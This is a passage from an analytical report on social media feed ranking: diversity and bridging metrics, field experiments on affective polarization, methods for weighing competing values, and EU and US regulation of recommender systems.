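distance = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

M is the average of the two mixes. H is entropy, which measures how evenly a mix is spread. With two viewpoints, H is 1 for an even split and 0 if one viewpoint takes all the space. For the deliberative target of 50/50, M is 65/35, so the distance is 0.93 − 0.36 − 0.50 = 0.07.

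| Model | Target mix (for / against) | Distance of the feed from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory | 80 / 20 | 0 |
| Deliberative | 50 / 50 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 20 / 80 | 0.28 |

The same five articles score perfectly under one model and poorly under another. Their order also affects the score. If positions are weighted as in NDCG, moving the opponents' article from last to first reduces the distance to the deliberative target from 0.12 to 0.02.

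Choosing which viewpoints to count is harder than calculating the metric. A two-way split leaves out the resident who wants to close the swimming pool instead of raising the tax. The metric also measures only what the app displays, so a reader who always skips the opponents' article still has a diverse feed. Nor can it determine which model of democracy the publisher should adopt.

### Bridging

Bridging content is content that people on both sides of a divide rate highly, or that has features thought to earn such ratings. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik and colleagues (2022) quote a definition of bridging-based ranking as ranking that rewards behaviour that leads to "positive interactions across diverse audiences, even when the topic may be divisive". According to the review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, such a ranking would highlight moderate voices and reveal where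 the two sides already agree.

A simple scoring rule gives each post the lower of the two sides' ratings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that does this with ratings from 1 to 5. The posts and ratings here are invented.

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on police misconduct | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
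| Volunteers rebuild a flooded school | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Joke about a Republican governor | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |

Ranking by the average rating puts the misconduct report first, but ranking by the lower rating puts the school first, because one side's enthusiasm then can't make up for the other side's dislike.

The rule needs to know who belongs to which side. Birdwatch, the Twitter program now called Community Notes, avoids this. Its users write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and its algorithm infers the divide from the ratings:

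predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is in general. The last term multiplies the rater's position on the inferred divide by the note's. Suppose μ is 0.5 and raters are at either +1 or −1 on the divide. If one group gives a note 1 and the other gives it 0, the last term explains the whole difference and iₙ is 0. If both groups give it 1, the last term is 0 and iₙ is 0.5. Ranking notes by iₙ therefore favours those that both groups find helpful. In surveys, Wojcik and colleagues found that people of different political affiliations considered notes selected this way more helpful than those chosen by a method without bridging.

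Neither rule measures whether a post is true or important. A comforting falsehood that both parties like would score well. Bridging can also conflict with normative diversity. Under the critical model of democracy, the misconduct report belongs near the top of the feed, but the bridging rule ranks it below the school post.

### Beliefs formed from three posts

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports an experiment that directly compared bridging with other ways of ranking. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted up, voted down or ignored 72 short posts on six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on the same topics, read a feed of three posts, and stated their beliefs again.

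The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* compares five ways of picking posts for a feed: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, or by how much the researchers expected a post to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs. The feed based on approval from the reader's own side produced more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other, but readers rated it as more insightful. The feed based on approval from both sides increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. The feed chosen for accuracy made factual judgments more accurate than the random and engagement feeds did.

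This is fairly direct evidence that people can be pleased with a feed that misinforms them. But the participants read only three posts and answered immediately, and an abstract for an earlier version of the paper reports only partial support for the hypotheses. The feed from the reader's own side also only roughly matches what platforms show, since X's ranking promotes many posts that users disagree with.

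### Reranking hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested an intervention on people's own feeds. *Science* published the work in 2025. The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight features:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
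- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- social distance
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed the ten-day study with a browser extension that reordered their For You feeds. The first three days were a baseline. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more in another, each with its own control group. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees.

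| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the study | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party after the study | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

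The researchers equate the changes in warmth with about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. Surveys after the study found no significant lasting difference in emotions. The two effects on warmth are almost the same size, although one group's exposure changed four times as much as the other's. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that chance could explain this, so the experiment can't show how the effect depends on the size of the change in exposure.

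Neither experiment found a significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. People in the first group liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group, and a larger study might have found such a drop significant. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, ranking by engagement would promote hostile political posts mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

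An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain said the results cover one platform over a short period during a heated election. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for much longer.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose rankers that might improve relations between groups. A panel of experts judged the entries, and three were tested alongside two rankers that the organizers chose. A browser extension altered participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, with about 2,700 in the control group and 1,300 to 1,450 in each of the five treatment groups.

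Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by their average score from six classifiers that Google's Jigsaw unit had trained to detect reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The team had dropped a seventh classifier, for nuance, because it mostly picked up comment length.

**Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same average and subtracted points for nine negative features, such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.

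Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with others that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". It scored each replacement by the lower of the two predicted ratings and required a score of at least 3 out of 5.

**Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, often with surprising posts such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.

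**Add News** filled up to 15% of the feed with reports from 95 reliable outlets on topics close to the user's own. A quarter of the reports came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

The main measure was an index of affective polarization, which combined the gap in people's warmth toward the two parties with how comfortable they were having friends in each. The table gives effects on polarization and reported experience in standard deviations, and effects on active time in minutes per day. Asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5% level.

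| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

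On Reddit, active time fell by 0.2 minutes a day across all arms. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by 1.5 degrees. This estimate is less certain than the one for the index, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.0 to +0.1. Roughly half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, so their 2.1-degree result is not quite comparable to this one.

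Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it. News knowledge didn't improve either, even for people who got extra news. The researchers measured it narrowly, by asking which of five recent headlines were true, but a publisher can't count on extra news in the feed to make readers better informed. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

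The evidence for bridging in particular is weaker than the combined result suggests. Diverse Approval comes closest to the definition of bridging, and its effect was the smallest. The team never systematically checked whether the language model's guesses about average Republicans and Democrats matched what real ones thought. Besides promoting bridging posts, the two arms with significant effects on polarization demoted hostile posts or added news. However, the study was too small to establish that any of the five rankers works better than another.

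Polarization was lower in all five arms than in the control group, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that a broad range of rankers might help. But the arms share that control group, so an unusual one would have pushed all five results in the same direction. The combined effect on polarization has a p-value of roughly 0.02. With ten primary outcomes, at least one would reach that level by chance fairly often, and the effect would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many.

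### Who stayed, and what the extension could reach

The organizers contacted more than 250,000 people. About 17,100 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week, but only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. People dropped out at similar rates in the treatment and control groups, so the comparison between them is probably fair. The results may still not apply to the many people who wouldn't install such an extension or would soon remove it.

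Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, because the extension couldn't change feeds in phone apps. Someone in the news arm could read extra reports on her computer and then scroll through her ordinary feed on her phone. The tool Piccardi and colleagues used has the same limit, as Makin reported in *Scientific American*.

### The cost in engagement and experience

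The Challenge's results were presented with the claim that platforms can reduce polarization "without sacrificing engagement". This seems right for X, where time spent rose in four of the five arms. But on Facebook, browser use fell by 0.37 minutes a day from only about 5.5 minutes, a drop of around 7%. Across all three platforms, time spent fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance.

The combined figures for time also need checking. They match the supplement's figures for the two Jigsaw rankers alone to within a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of the five arms would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook and +0.13 on X. The pooling method could explain some difference from a simple average, but the paper doesn't explain why adding three more arms, one of which cut time on X by half a minute, left the estimates unchanged.

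Users reported a slightly worse experience. The index measures whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organizers suggest that the decline occurred because they had no chance to refine the rankers with users, or because news about the other side is depressing. If the second explanation is right, users have a slightly worse experience in exchange for a benefit that goes partly to everyone else.

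### Misjudging what other people accept

A feed that favours the angriest accounts may also give users a false idea of how other people talk about politics and what they tolerate. William Brady and his colleagues tested this on Bluesky. According to Northwestern University (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", limited how much users saw from accounts that post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear.

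The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reports that the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content most, by up to about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it compared with the chronological feed. According to reading notes on the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement feed also made users' estimates of what others consider acceptable about five points less accurate. Unexpectedly, users underestimated how much toxic political talk their peers would tolerate. The notes also report that the redesigned feed made these estimates more accurate and that users enjoyed Bluesky at least as much as before.

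The redesigned feed did not significantly change animosity between the parties. However, the team had planned the study to detect effects of 0.20 standard deviations, so it would almost certainly have missed one of 0.03. The null result therefore doesn't contradict the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of that engagement.

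### Whether such small effects matter

Narrowing a gap of 40 degrees to 38.5 will not by itself change how people in a country argue. The organizers of the Challenge accept that the effect is small but give reasons to care about it. Polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a 1.5-degree reduction would undo about two and a half years of that increase. One-off interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects wear off, while a platform can leave a new ranking in place for everyone.

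They also expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker, because it would reach phones. Less polarized users would also share less polarizing material with their friends, and politicians and journalists would adapt their posts to the new ranking.

The point about phones is the most secure. If half of a typical participant's browsing was on her phone and the effect grows in proportion, covering phones too would raise the effect to about 3 degrees. The expectation about politicians could turn out either way. Once a campaign knows that the ranking favors compassion and personal stories, it can present an attack on immigrants as a mother's tearful account of a crime. Nobody had written the posts in the Challenge to score well with the classifiers, so it probably tested the classifiers at their best.

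Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram limited reshares, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or restored a chronological feed, and found no effect on polarization. The organizers think these changes failed because they didn't target the relevant content. That is plausible, and the results of Piccardi and colleagues support it, but so far only two experiments on live feeds have shown that better-targeted changes work.

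### Whether less polarization is better

Political hostility is sometimes justified. If a party proposes to take the vote away from a minority, members of that minority have reason to feel cold toward it, and a feed that made them feel warmer toward the party would not serve their interests. Opposition to cooperation between the parties, one of the eight features that Piccardi and colleagues looked for, can also be a considered political position. Because they set a threshold of four features, a post that merely argues against a compromise would not be flagged, but one that argues furiously might be.

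Stray and colleagues reply that they want to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus. They draw on theorists who consider disagreement essential to democracy. The weights in their most successful reordering partly fit this aim. Compassion has a weight of 1/6 and moral outrage −1/18, so a post with the maximum classifier score for both still gains about 0.11, unless it also contains threats or insults.

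Their measurements support the reply less well. A feeling thermometer records only warmth, so it gives the same reading whether someone has learned to argue fairly or has stopped caring. The outcomes closer to destructive conflict, such as support for violence, did not change. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers find little connection between affective polarization and support for undemocratic behaviour. If those researchers are right, the rankers changed a proxy without benefiting democracy much. It is also hard to count people's cooler feelings toward their own party as a gain, since a movement for a just cause needs some loyalty among its members.

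### Changing attitudes without being asked

A user who opens X to see what her friends are saying may reasonably feel manipulated if its owner has tuned the ranking to make her like Republicans more, even if she would have welcomed the result. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, but 74% of those in the study by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no effect on their experience of X. This helps an experiment, because people who don't know what has changed can't give the answers they think the researchers want. On a real platform, it would mean the company was changing users' political feelings without their knowledge.

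Existing feeds already influence users' political feelings and opinions. Seeing more hostile posts made people colder toward the other party, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm moved some users' political opinions. A company that knows this is still responsible for the effects if it leaves its ranking alone. When its feed influences people as a side effect, the company has a duty to look for harm and reduce it. Choosing posts in order to change how people feel needs a further justification, especially when the same technique could favour one party.

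Brady replies differently in Kellogg Insight, saying that his team makes no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evens out the voices in a user's network. Correcting an overrepresentation of extreme accounts is easier to defend than promoting chosen attitudes, because it gives users a more accurate picture and lets them decide how to feel about it. However, the redesigned feed also reduced toxic posts, which is a decision about content.

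By this standard, the rankers in the Challenge differ a good deal. Add News gives people information from a published list of sources, and a platform could label every inserted report. Challenging Stereotypes is harder to justify. It draws on research showing that people think their political opponents are more extreme than they really are, so a few surprising posts might correct that impression. But it selects these posts because they are unusual, and a reader who saw enough of them could wrongly conclude that most conservatives are fond of Democrats.

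A platform could reduce the problem by telling users what the ranking is meant to do and letting them turn it off. If a ranker stopped working once people knew about it, that would suggest it had depended on their ignorance. Several members of the Challenge team are building open-source software that lets Bluesky users choose such feeds or create their own. Letting users choose largely answers the charge of manipulation, but it limits the benefit to society. Few people use ranking controls, and the small group behind most toxic engagement seems unlikely to choose a feed designed to calm them.

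## Trade-offs between values, and who sets the weights

A platform that lets users turn off a feed designed to calm political quarrels trades some benefit to society for users' freedom. Most rankings involve trade-offs like this. Designers can make them with a weighted sum, a minimum requirement or a strict priority, and which method they choose can matter as much as the numbers they use.

### Combining goods that conflict

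Suppose a designer is choosing among three rankings. She has scored each from 0 to 10 for engagement and for endorsement, meaning how much users would approve, on reflection, of what the ranking shows them.

| Ranking | Engagement | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 10 |

One ranking dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of rankings that no other ranking dominates. X, Y and Z all lie on it, but a fourth ranking with scores of 3 and 3 would not, because Y dominates it. The designer could discard that fourth ranking without deciding which goal matters more, but she has to decide that to choose between X, Y and Z.

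A weighted sum gives engagement a weight of w and endorsement a weight of 1 − w. X then scores 10w, Z scores 10(1 − w), and Y scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Either X or Z always scores at least 5, so no weights select Y, because the point halfway between X and Z, with 5 on each goal, is better than Y on both. If Y had scored 6 on each goal, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. With the original scores, an engineer who tried every weight would find only the two extremes, and moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 would replace the feed that users endorse most with the one they endorse least.

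With a minimum requirement, the system maximizes one goal among the options that reach a set level on another. If endorsement must be at least 3, X is excluded, and the system picks Y over Z because Y scores 4 on engagement and Z scores 0. The bridging rule that scores a post by the lower of two ratings would also pick Y here, since Y's lower score is 4 and the lower score for both X and Z is 0.

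Y may not be worth having, though, because a platform could average 5 on each goal by showing X on half of a user's visits and Z on the other half. That mix is better than Y if only averages matter, but a user who finds every second visit worthless might reasonably prefer a steady 4. A small change in a minimum can also have a large effect. Raising the required endorsement from 4 to 4.1 would replace Y with Z and cut engagement from 4 to 0.

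Under strict priority, the second goal matters only when rankings tie on the first. Putting endorsement first selects Z, and would still select Z over a ranking that scored 10 for engagement and 9.9 for endorsement. Few goals deserve that much protection, though a ban on illegal posts may. Strict priority is more useful when scores are coarse and ties are common, as in the simulated Twitter timeline that put the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets first.

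Working systems mix these methods. An engineer at a Chinese commerce platform told Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, that his team sorts items by predicted accuracy, then adjusts the list so that the top ten cover at least three categories.

Many academic papers propose recommenders that pursue several goals at once, but agreement between them may be weak evidence. KInIT examined five of these papers and found that researchers had reused code and evaluation methods that contained errors, spreading the mistakes from paper to paper.

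### Why data alone can't supply a weight

Experiments can measure how much a gain on one goal reduces performance on another. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, rankers that slightly reduced polarization may also have slightly reduced time spent. Better data would make these estimates more precise, but somebody would still have to judge whether the gain justified the loss.

Setting the weights is an ethical judgement because some people gain and others lose. Suppose a new weight makes a million users slightly more satisfied and a thousand teenagers much more unhappy with their bodies. A designer who adds these effects up has to decide how many small gains make up for one serious harm. The designer can't get that number from click logs or from surveys in which people report only on themselves.

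A company that chooses whichever weights maximize retention is still making a value judgment, because it treats keeping users as the good to pursue. Those weights are also hard to find. Suppose half of all users open an app on a given day, and a new weight would raise that to 50.1%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the rise takes nearly 4 million people in each group of an experiment. A formula with only ten weights, each of which can be low, medium or high, has 59,049 versions, so no company can test them all with groups that large.

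Engineers therefore estimate the link between short-term behaviour and retention from existing data, but these estimates can be misleading. People who comment a lot may return often because they were keen to begin with, in which case getting other people to comment won't make them return more often. Effects can also reverse within two years, as they did in Facebook's test of removing quality terms. If a company waits two years for an answer, its users and their posts may have changed by then.

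### What practitioners and users mean by the same value

Chen and colleagues used value-sensitive design to compare the people who build a recommender with the people who use it. In April and May 2021, they interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about a large platform for ordering meals and other local services. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. The researchers narrowed the discussion to five values through a literature review, two focus groups and the interviews.

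| Value | Practitioners | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Put accuracy first and judged it by clicks and purchases | Wanted more variety and new places to try |
| Privacy | Used permitted, anonymized data | Worried about companies sharing data and about what the system inferred |
| Transparency | Attached short reasons, such as "delicious and hygienic" | Overlooked these reasons or found them empty |
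| Fairness | Wanted little-known merchants to get exposure | Feared paying more than others for the same item |
| Trustworthiness | Vetted merchants and filtered out fake reviews | Lost trust over a few bad cases |

Practitioners and users often meant different things by the same value, and they didn't always care about it equally. Most users weren't concerned about the system's transparency, for example, and some weren't worried about privacy. Practitioners considered it fair for the platform to give little-known restaurants more exposure, but one user said that whenever he saw a new shop recommended, he felt it must be paying a lot of money. Giving fairness more weight could therefore make the system seem less fair to customers even if it became fairer to merchants.

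Anonymizing data also could not address some of the privacy concerns. One customer said that after he left a bad review, the shopkeeper phoned him repeatedly to get him to withdraw it, and that he was afraid because the shopkeeper knew where he was.

The findings on trust show that practitioners looked at average performance, while users judged the system by its worst recommendations, such as a counterfeit brand or a restaurant with hygiene problems. Chen and colleagues compare this to a barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. A weighted sum lets a hundred good suggestions make up for one dangerous one, so a minimum requirement would fit these users' judgement better.

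Thirty interviews can show what kinds of disagreement exist but not how common they are. The researchers interviewed no merchants, although much of what practitioners said about fairness concerned merchants. The researchers also dropped control and autonomy from their list of values because participants said little about either. Several users considered the platform's recommendations low-stakes, and people might care more about control over a news feed than over a list of restaurants.

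In Project HERMES, KInIT first asked whose values should count. The team sorted groups by how strongly the recommender affected their values and how much influence they had over its design, then gave priority to those who were strongly affected but had little influence. Participants used a five-point scale to rate the 31 values from the catalogue described earlier. Their ratings produced a top ten for each group, and they then discussed conflicts in scenario-based workshops. Business staff emphasized the organization's goals and efficiency, developers preferred values they could measure, and outsiders cared most about well-being and society. KInIT's article doesn't include the number of participants or the top-ten lists, so readers can't tell how much the groups' priorities differed.

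Even complete lists might not combine into one set of priorities. Suppose the three groups ranked three values like this (the rankings are invented).

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Accuracy | Well-being | Efficiency |
| Outsiders | Well-being | Efficiency | Accuracy |
| Business staff | Efficiency | Accuracy | Well-being |

Two of the three groups rank accuracy above well-being, two rank well-being above efficiency, and two rank efficiency above accuracy. Each value therefore loses to another in a majority vote, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the winner. Averaging numerical ratings avoids this cycle, but then someone has to decide whether ten developers should count as much as ten million users.

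### Who should decide

The case for letting the company set the weights is that its staff have the logs, can test a weight within weeks and can quickly correct a mistake. Users who dislike the result can also leave, though this is hard if their friends stay on the network. But the company usually earns money from one side of the trade-off. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the report of a working group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, concludes that misaligned incentives are the main reason alternatives to engagement ranking are rare.

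Users have a stronger claim to decide how they spend their own time, and they differ too much for one set of weights to suit them all. But few use the controls they have. The Armenian news site mitk.am, in *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), quotes an EU official who said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose its non-personalized feed. The rest aren't necessarily content, because non-personalized feeds are often hard to find and unpleasant to use. A more serious objection to individual choice is that one person's settings can't protect people outside the app or keep a town well informed.

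Communities can set standards that a company might not think of. Bluesky lets anyone run a feed. The operator's server sends the app an ordered list of posts, and the app fetches and displays them. A group of birdwatchers can rank clear photographs of rare species first, and a local newspaper can rank reports on the council above arguments about it. Readers who dislike a feed's ranking can switch feeds without losing the accounts they follow, which makes leaving much easier than it is on Facebook.

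However, a community can build a feed to humiliate outsiders, and its members' approval does not reduce the harm to the victims. Running a third-party feed also costs money, so the operator of a popular one may start selling places in its ranking. The arrangement works on Bluesky partly because posts there are public. On a network where people share photos only with friends, an outside operator would need access to posts whose authors never agreed to it.

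Public deliberation could take into account people who don't use a platform. The platform might randomly select users and other residents, have them hear evidence for several days, and apply their conclusions to everyone. Moehring and colleagues suggest such processes as one way to learn what users value in the long run. Participants would be better informed than people answering a survey in the middle of a feed, and they could consider harms that no single user sees. But whoever picks the experts and frames the options has a lot of influence, and a company can ignore any advice that costs it too much.

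Designers could infer the weights without asking participants to discuss numbers. They could show participants several working feeds, describe what each had done in tests, and ask them to choose one. If participants preferred a ranking with 6 on each goal to X and Z, that would imply a w between 0.4 and 0.6. If they preferred Y with its original scores, no value of w would explain that choice, and the designers would have to use a minimum.

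The best argument for letting the state set the weights is that it can bind every company at once. A platform that gives up engagement on its own may lose users to its rivals, but not if they all follow the same rule. But a government that can set the weight on political posts can favour itself. This danger is smaller when the law regulates how companies disclose and offer their rankings and leaves the weights alone, as most existing law does.

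### The Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. Platforms that offer a choice of rankings must also give users an easily accessible way to switch between them. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with over 45 million users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling (automated personalization based on a person's data or behaviour).

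Neither article says which values a ranking should serve, and companies have complied rather minimally. Moehring and colleagues reviewed the disclosures and found long lists of signals but little about their weights. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about weights, and both said that engagement counts most. No platform disclosed the metrics it uses to judge its recommenders or the teams that build them. The options without profiling were chronological or other non-personalized feeds.

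Regulators have started to test whether users can reach these options in practice. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations of Meta on May 5, 2026 (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). They concern whether users can directly and at any time select a feed that doesn't use profiling, and whether the design of Facebook and Instagram manipulates them away from it. The digital rights network EDRi says it filed a complaint about this with three other organizations 13 months earlier (*Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*, 2026).

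The European Commission has gone further under a separate duty, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 it gave its preliminary view that TikTok should change its basic design, including its recommender. In July it reached a preliminary finding against the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram (Chapman, 2026, *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*). On November 6 it addressed the ranking itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. It objects that the more a user interacts with videos about, for instance, sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends.

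Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists changes the Commission suggested, such as relying more on explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time to recommend content. If TikTok had to stop using viewing time, a regulator would in effect have set its weight to zero. This is easy to defend for a teenager who can't stop watching videos that make her feel worse, since the system recommends more of them because she watches them. But a user who never presses any buttons gives the system almost nothing else to go on, so her recommendations would probably get worse.

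TikTok, which can still respond, called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The first fine under the Act, €120 million for X, was for matters other than ranking, such as the site's blue check marks (Fabbri, 2026).

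The Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, which would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Critics object that users would have to turn on the protection themselves, and Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to them. The Social Democrats in the European Parliament want non-personalized recommendations as the default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Since most people keep the default setting, this would protect many more of them than an off switch, but it would also take away recommendations that many users value and give frequent posters an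 advantage.

### State laws in the United States

American states have concentrated on minors. Moehring and colleagues counted more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024, of which more than a dozen became law. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act and New York's SAFE for Kids Act limit the personal data that platforms may use to recommend content to minors. These laws go further than Article 38, which only gives users an option. Minnesota's 2024 law instead requires platforms to disclose how they weight content quality and users' explicit preferences against engagement, and to report every product experiment on more than 1,000 users.

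Many state laws on social media have faced free speech challenges under the First Amendment. By March 2025 courts had blocked broad child safety laws in Arkansas, Ohio, Mississippi, Texas and Utah. But in late 2024 a federal court in California allowed that state's restrictions on feeds for minors to take effect while blocking other parts of the law. The court distinguished algorithms that convey a point of view, for example by removing certain content, from functional ones that optimize for time spent.

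If that distinction survives, a feed that ranks purely by viewing time would have less constitutional protection than one that ranks by its owner's idea of quality. The distinction is also hard to apply to a formula that uses both. States can also influence platforms through lawsuits. In September 2026 TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers.

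### The "Better Feeds" proposals

Moehring and colleagues think lawmakers are wrong to treat chronological feeds as the main alternative to engagement ranking. If users try a poor chronological feed and go back, companies can claim that people prefer engagement ranking. The working group instead wants rankings to serve "long-term value", which it defines by users' deliberate, forward-looking preferences. Its main proposals, which it wrote with American law in mind, are as follows:

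- Platforms disclose their input data and weights, how they measure long-term value, and the metrics by which they judge product teams.
- Users can choose between recommenders, at least one of which supports long-term value, and platforms honour their stated preferences about content.
- Minors get such a recommender by default, or a non-personalized one if the platform knows too little about what serves them.
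- Platforms continuously run experiments that exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and submit to independent audits.

For other countries, the group also recommends that platforms set everyone's default to a recommender designed for long-term value and measure harm to at-risk groups.

One objection is that "long-term value" is vague enough for a company to keep its old ranking under a new name. The report requires predictions of value to rest on preferences people have expressed. But it also lists daily active use among the ways a platform might measure long-term value, and people return daily to services they wish they used less. The disclosure rules would at least let outsiders see that a company had chosen this measure.

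An engineer interviewed by Chen and colleagues feared that competitors would use full disclosure of a system to beat it, and spammers could use it too. As a compromise, the working group proposes publishing only each weight's quartile, meaning whether it is in the largest quarter of the weights, the next largest, and so on. But quartiles could hide a change that reorders posts. In the example of the two posts, raising the weight on a survey answer from 1 to 2 reversed their order, and in a formula with hundreds of weights both values could easily fall in the same quartile. Companies could also publish one set of team metrics and use another, so the group recommends auditing these too.

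American courts may not allow compulsory disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making companies disclose their policies on categories such as hate speech. Moehring and colleagues wrote their core proposals to avoid such conflicts but say they can't guarantee that courts would uphold them.

The fallback for minors is hard to reconcile with the group's criticism of non-personalized feeds. It makes more sense as an incentive, since a company that dislikes the fallback can avoid it by finding out what serves teenagers. For adults, the core proposals cover value to users but leave out people who never use the app. A family humiliated by a town's gossip feed would gain nothing from a recommender optimized for its readers' long-term preferences if those readers still enjoyed the gossip on reflection.

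The year-long experiments would help detect delayed harm that short tests miss, and published results would give lawmakers and citizens' panels better evidence than leaked memos. But people in the exempt group would also miss changes meant to protect them, unless the rules made an exception for safety. And if a new formula led publishers to write angrier posts, those posts would reach the exempt group too, so the comparison would understate the formula's effect.

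## Delegating the search for information to a personal agent

Disclosure rules and better defaults would change the feeds that platforms build. A user could also bypass those feeds and have her own software look for what she wants. Researchers were building such software in the early 1990s, and they faced several of the same problems as designers of today's agents.

### Agents before language models

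In 1994 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. At the time, computer users had to start every task themselves and monitor everything the machine did. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, Maes argued that this would have to change if untrained people were to make good use of computers and networks. She proposed "indirect management", in which the user works with a program that resembles a personal assistant and gradually learns the user's habits.

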